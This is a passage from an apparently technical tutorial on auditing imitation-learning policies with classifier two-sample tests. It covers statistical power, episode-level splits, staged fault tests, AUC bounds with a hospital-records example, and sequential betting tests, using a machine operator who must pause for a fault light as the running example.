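If the distributions are equal, the classifier can only guess. Its accuracy on n held-out episodes then varies around 1/2 with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). With 1,000 episodes, its accuracy would exceed 52.6% only 5% of the time.

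The auditor can also carry out the last step by permutation. This means shuffling the labels of the held-out episodes many times, recomputing the accuracy each time, and checking how often it reaches the accuracy obtained with the true labels. In *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, a review for physicists, Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026) point out that this works with any measure of difference, not only accuracy.

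### Why the training discriminator is unsuitable

The discriminator left over from training is poorly suited to auditing the finished imitator. The imitator was trained to fool that particular network, so the network can be expected to fail to distinguish it from the demonstrator even if differences remain. The discriminator has also processed the demonstrator's recordings many times and may have memorised them, which would make the imitator look worse than it is. The discriminator's last update may also predate the finished policy.

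Judges of language models have the same problem, since some of the accuracy Ma and colleagues measured may come from memorised answers. Testing a new judge on prompts that neither it nor the student had trained on would show how much of that accuracy reflects a real difference.

The demonstrator's held-out episodes must also be absent from the imitator's training data. An imitator that only replayed its training recordings would match them perfectly, but comparing it with new recordings might reveal the copying. A new classifier with the same design and inputs as the old discriminator would miss the same differences. The auditor should therefore vary the design and supply whole episodes, since a classifier given only single steps misses differences that depend on history.

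### Episodes as the unit of the test

The steps of one trajectory resemble each other, which can spoil the test. Suppose the temperature in a workshop is constant within each shift but varies between shifts. If steps from the same shift appear in both the training and held-out sets, the classifier can learn which temperatures belong to which operator's shifts, and so score well even if the two operators behave identically. Splitting the data by episode prevents this. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution in *ICare-DT*, a paper on forecasting for intensive-care patients. When comparing simulated records with real ones, they kept both kinds of record for each patient on the same side of every split.

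Counting steps as independent also exaggerates the evidence. Suppose the auditor tests the classifier on 100 held-out shifts of 100 steps each, and its successes on any two steps of a shift have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of its accuracy is then 1 + 99 · 0.1, or 10.9, times as large as for independent steps. An accuracy of 51.5% would be three standard deviations above chance if all 10,000 steps were independent, but here it is less than one. If the auditor permutes labels, all the steps of an episode must share one label.

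### The best possible accuracy

Let P and Q be the demonstrator's and the imitator's distributions over episodes, and let A be the set of episodes that the classifier attributes to the imitator. With equal numbers from each source, the classifier is right on a fraction Q(A) of the imitator's episodes and 1 − P(A) of the demonstrator's, so

accuracy = ½ · Q(A) + ½ · (1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½ · (Q(A) − P(A)).

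The difference Q(A) − P(A) is at most the total variation distance (TV), and equals it when A contains exactly the episodes that are more likely under the imitator. The best possible accuracy is therefore 1/2 + TV/2.

A test's power is its probability of detecting a difference that exists. For a classifier whose true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive the approximation

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) ),

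where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a 5% test. Setting the power to 80% and ε to TV/2 gives n ≈ 6.2/TV² when the distance is small.

| Total variation | Best accuracy | Held-out episodes for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 23 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 620 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 62,000 |
| 0.005 | 50.25% | 250,000 |

These figures assume that training finds the best classifier, and they don't count the episodes used to train it. A more flexible classifier may find more of the difference, but it typically needs more training episodes, which leaves fewer for the test.

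The original 2016 experiments mostly concerned large differences. A network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons separated conference papers from different research fields in essentially every trial, using 138 to 394 held-out papers. When both samples came from the same field, it raised a false alarm in 0.2% of trials. It also told positive from negative facial expressions in 99.7% of trials. More flexible classifiers did not do noticeably better. These results support using the method to detect differences that affect most examples, but not rare ones.

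### The fault light

For the fault-light imitator, the total variation distance over whole shifts is 0.005. The fault light stays off in 199 of every 200 shifts, and in those shifts even the ideal classifier can only guess. The accuracy test needs about 250,000 held-out shifts, half of them from the demonstrator. One machine working three shifts a day would take 114 years to produce the demonstrator's half. For a classifier that judges single steps, the distance is only 0.00005, and the test would need about 2.5 billion steps, or 25 million shifts.

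The number is so large because the guesses about ordinary shifts add noise. Suppose the auditor moves the cut-off so that the classifier answers "imitator" only when the machine runs under a lit light. Every ordinary shift then gets the same answer and adds no noise to a test based on permuted labels. If five shifts are flagged and all come from the imitator, permuting the labels would produce such a result about 1 time in 32. The test reaches 80% power with about 1,350 held-out shifts from each operator, a total nearly 100 times smaller than before. But the classifier must first have learned the rule, and a few thousand training shifts contain only a handful of lit lights.

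An auditor who already suspects that the imitator responds wrongly to the fault light can check what it does each time the light comes on. This happens about five times in 1,000 of the imitator's shifts. If the demonstrator is known to always pause, a single failure to pause proves that the two differ.

Switching the light on deliberately is quicker still. Suppose the auditor stages five faults for each operator, and the demonstrator pauses every time while the imitator never does. If the two were equally likely to pause, a split this extreme against the imitator would have a probability of 1 in 252.

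| Audit of the imitator that never pauses | Amount of data |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single-step classifier | 25 million shifts |
| Accuracy of a whole-shift classifier | 250,000 shifts |
| Count of ignored fault lights | 1,000 shifts for about five occurrences |
| Staged faults | About 10 |

Auditors can make the same saving with language models. If a teacher adds a warning to 1 answer in 200, an auditor can test whether the student has dropped it by writing roughly ten prompts that call for it.

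### What staged tests can establish

A staged test can also support a positive conclusion. If an imitator pauses at all ten of ten staged faults, we can be 95% confident that it ignores fewer than 26% of such faults, because an imitator that ignored 26% would pause at all ten only 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 faults without a failure. If the policy network outputs explicit action probabilities, the auditor can show it a lit light and read off the probability of a pause without running any episodes.

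The conclusion carries over to real faults only if the staged ones look the same to the imitator. Suppose a real fault makes the machine vibrate before the light comes on, and the imitator senses vibration. It might then carry on working, even if it paused when the light came on in a staged fault without vibration. Some hazards are too dangerous to stage with a human demonstrator. For those, the auditor has to rely on recordings or on a written rule for what the demonstrator should do.

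The main limit of staging is that somebody has to think of the situation, but a classifier can help find situations to stage. If C is its estimate of the probability that an episode came from the demonstrator, then C/(1 − C) estimates the ratio of the demonstrator's probability for that episode to the imitator's. Diefenbacher and colleagues recommend examining the episodes with extreme ratios. A very high ratio marks behaviour that the imitator shows too rarely, and a ratio near zero marks behaviour that it shows too often. The auditor should score the demonstrator's episodes as well as the imitator's, because a response that the imitator has dropped altogether appears only in the demonstrator's. Any pattern among the extreme cases, such as a lit light, is a candidate for staging.

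Gavranovič and Kerševan (2023), in *Systematic Evaluation of Generative Machine Learning Capability to Simulate Distributions of Observables*, used this approach on models that generate simulated particle collisions. They reported the classifier's AUC, which is the probability that it rates a random generated example as more likely to be generated than a random real one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Their best model had an AUC very close to 0.5, but the events with extreme ratios deviated from the real distribution most clearly in its tails, where the model had seen few training examples. Physicists search for new particles in exactly those tails, so the AUC was a poor indication of how serious the errors were for that purpose.

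### No difference found

Diefenbacher and colleagues explain that an AUC near 0.5 may mean that the model is faithful or that the classifier has failed to learn the relevant differences. Gavranovič and Kerševan therefore go too far when they write that one can conclude two samples are equivalent if a classifier cannot distinguish them.

Buckley, Pang and colleagues (2024) found such a failure in *Inductive Simulation of Calorimeter Showers with Normalizing Flows*. They generated simulated readings from a particle detector with 40,500 cells and trained two classifiers to separate them from the output of a standard physics simulation. The classifier that received the energy in every cell had an AUC of 0.911, while the one that received only summaries, such as the total energy in each layer, had an AUC of 0.941. The summaries can be calculated from the cell energies, so an ideal classifier would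 do at least as well with the full data. The researchers suspect that their network was too small for the full data. The weaker classifier's AUC varied by only about 0.003 across ten training runs, so agreement between repeated runs does not show that a classifier has found every difference.

A failed test supports an upper limit on what that trained classifier can detect. If it classifies exactly half of 10,000 held-out episodes correctly, its true accuracy is below 50.8% with 95% confidence. The rates at which it labels episodes from the two sources "imitator" therefore differ by less than 1.6 percentage points. A different classifier might still separate the two sources perfectly.

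No test can turn this into an upper limit on total variation without assumptions about the behaviour. An imitator that draws its episodes from a huge fixed list of genuine ones, like the list of 10¹² points in the smoothness example, can be at distance 1 from its demonstrator and still produce samples that almost always look like the demonstrator's. An upper limit is possible if, for example, the auditor knows there are only 200 possible outcomes and can measure the frequency of each.

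The probability of a named harm is much easier to bound. If the harm does not occur in n independent episodes of the imitator, its probability per episode is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 1,000 episodes the bound is 0.003, and a bound of one in a million requires 3 million episodes.

Diefenbacher and colleagues also question the value of testing for exact equality. A generative model never matches its target perfectly, so a sensitive test with enough data will always find some difference. They recommend measuring how large the differences are and where they lie. For an imitator, this means checking whether the remaining differences involve hazards or harmless habits.

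### An audit with a provable blind spot

Li and colleagues proved how little their audit could detect. They had added simulated responses to treatment to real hospital records to test whether prediction methods recovered the known effects. To check that the altered records were realistic, they trained a logistic regression, a classifier that bases its score on a weighted sum of its inputs. Its inputs were 644 summaries of each patient's record: the average, the spread, the share of missing values and the correlation between successive hours for each of 161 measurements and treatments. They decided in advance that the records would pass if the classifier's AUC was 0.75 or less.

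The audit was useful at first. The classifier distinguished an early version of the simulator's output from real records with an AUC of 0.9999, mainly because the simulator got the timing of measurements wrong. It gave a new value every hour for creatinine, a marker of kidney function, while the real records repeated the previous value in 97% of hours. After corrections, the full dataset of 200,825 hospital stays passed with an AUC of 0.572.

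Their theorem concerns the same classifier with unlimited data. If the real and simulated records have the same average for each of the 644 summaries, the best weights are all zero and the AUC is exactly 1/2, even if the records differ in other ways. When every weight is zero, every record gets the same score, and the rate at which the log loss changes with a given weight is proportional to the difference in that summary's average between the two sources. If the averages all match, these rates are all zero. Because the log loss of a logistic regression is convex, zero weights then minimize it.

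The imitator that pauses at random would pass such an audit if the classifier's only inputs were one number for the light and one for the pause, because both averages match the machine operator's. Adding the product of the two numbers as a third input would let the classifier detect the difference.

Under the theorem, the hospital audit can still detect more than differences in average measurements. The summaries include spread and hour-to-hour correlation, so the audit can detect heart rates that vary too much within each record. It misses differences that leave all 644 summary averages unchanged, such as a wrong relationship between heart rate and blood pressure.

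Li and colleagues also give a bound that holds for every classifier:

|AUC − 1/2| ≤ TV − TV²/2,

where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the classifier's inputs. An AUC of 0.572 therefore implies a distance of at least 0.074. No AUC implies an upper limit, since for any value one can construct two distributions at distance 1 that produce it.

An AUC pass mark of 0.75 would be lenient for an imitator, because the bound implies that even an ideal classifier cannot exceed it unless the total variation distance is above 0.29. An imitator could do something in 29% of episodes that its demonstrator never does and still pass. For the fault-light imitator, the highest possible AUC is 0.505.

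Further checks confirmed that passing the audit meant little. On a trial version with 3,000 patients, the audit gave an AUC of 0.641, but a more flexible classifier reached 0.735 with the same summaries. Differences beyond the averages may explain the gap, although the logistic regression also had only 640 training records to learn 644 weights. Three smaller sets of 400 records with simulated drug doses then passed the audit, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.73. But on the same stretches of record, the audit also failed to flag a shift of 15 beats per minute in every heart rate. The theorem does not explain that failure, because the shift changes an average. The lenient pass mark is a more likely reason.

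The choice of input mattered even more. For the three smaller sets, the classifier had received the real treatment records and the real pattern of missing values. When it instead received the simulator's stored files, which contained simulated doses and had the missing values filled in, the AUC rose to about 0.97. Li and colleagues call the pass weak evidence.

Their corrections followed failed audits, which is sensible, but if designers repeatedly fix what an audit finds and rerun the same audit, it gradually becomes another training discriminator. The risk is slight here because the corrections removed a real error and involved no tuning. An auditor of an imitator could reserve one classifier design and one set of recordings for a final test.

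### Audits that continue during use

A plant that uses an imitator collects data from new shifts every day, and its auditor will want to check the results as they arrive. Repeating an ordinary 5% test each day raises the overall chance of a false alarm well above 5%. A sequential test avoids this by treating the comparison as a series of bets.

The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each new pair of shifts, one from each operator, multiplies the stake by

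1 + λ · (f(imitator's shift) − f(demonstrator's shift)),

where f is a classifier's score between 0 and 1 and λ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the stake is at risk. If the two operators behave identically and shifts are independent, the two scores have the same average, so the stake stays at 1 on average. Ville's inequality, a theorem about fair bets, then limits the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 to 1/20. The auditor can check after every pair and report a difference as soon as the stake reaches 20. The auditor can also retrain the classifier between pairs, provided that it scores each pair before learning from it.

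With λ = 0.9 and a score of 1 for "light on and machine running", each fault light that the imitator ignores multiplies the stake by 1.9. Five ignored lights bring the stake to about 25, and it takes about 1,000 pairs of shifts on average to see five. If the classifier has not learned to recognise the fault, the stake may never grow, so a low stake, like an accuracy of 50%, does not prove closeness.

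### What an audit report should state

Reporting only that a classifier could not tell the imitator from the demonstrator leaves out most of what a reader needs. The table shows an invented report on a better imitator of the machine operator, one that does pause for the fault light.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Recurrent networks of three sizes with new weights, trained on 5,000 shifts from each operator |
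| Input | Light and action at all 100 steps, without sound or vibration |
| Held-out sample | 5,000 further shifts from each operator |
| Result | Best network 50.3% accurate, where chance alone exceeds 50.8% in 5% of tests |
| Smallest detectable difference | 2.5 percentage points between the rates of answering "imitator", at 80% power |
| Planted differences | Found an extra pause in 5% of shifts, missed it in 1% |
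| Situations staged | Fault light switched on 300 times, with a pause every time |

The planted differences test whether training finds the difference at all, which is an assumption of the power formula. The auditor alters a known share of the demonstrator's own recordings and runs the whole procedure on the altered and unaltered ones. Li and colleagues learned what their audit missed in much the same way, by changing real heart rates. The auditor should also report how many classifiers they tried and whether they fixed the pass mark before seeing the results. If the auditor picks the best of the three networks by held-out accuracy, the threshold for chance has to allow for that choice.

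In this invented case, the staged faults show with 95% confidence that the imitator ignores fewer than 1% of fault lights. If the light continues to come on in 1 shift in 200, the machine runs with the light on in fewer than 1 shift in 20,000. For hazards that nobody staged, the reader has only the classifier's result, which could easily miss a harmful response that occurs in 1 shift in 100.
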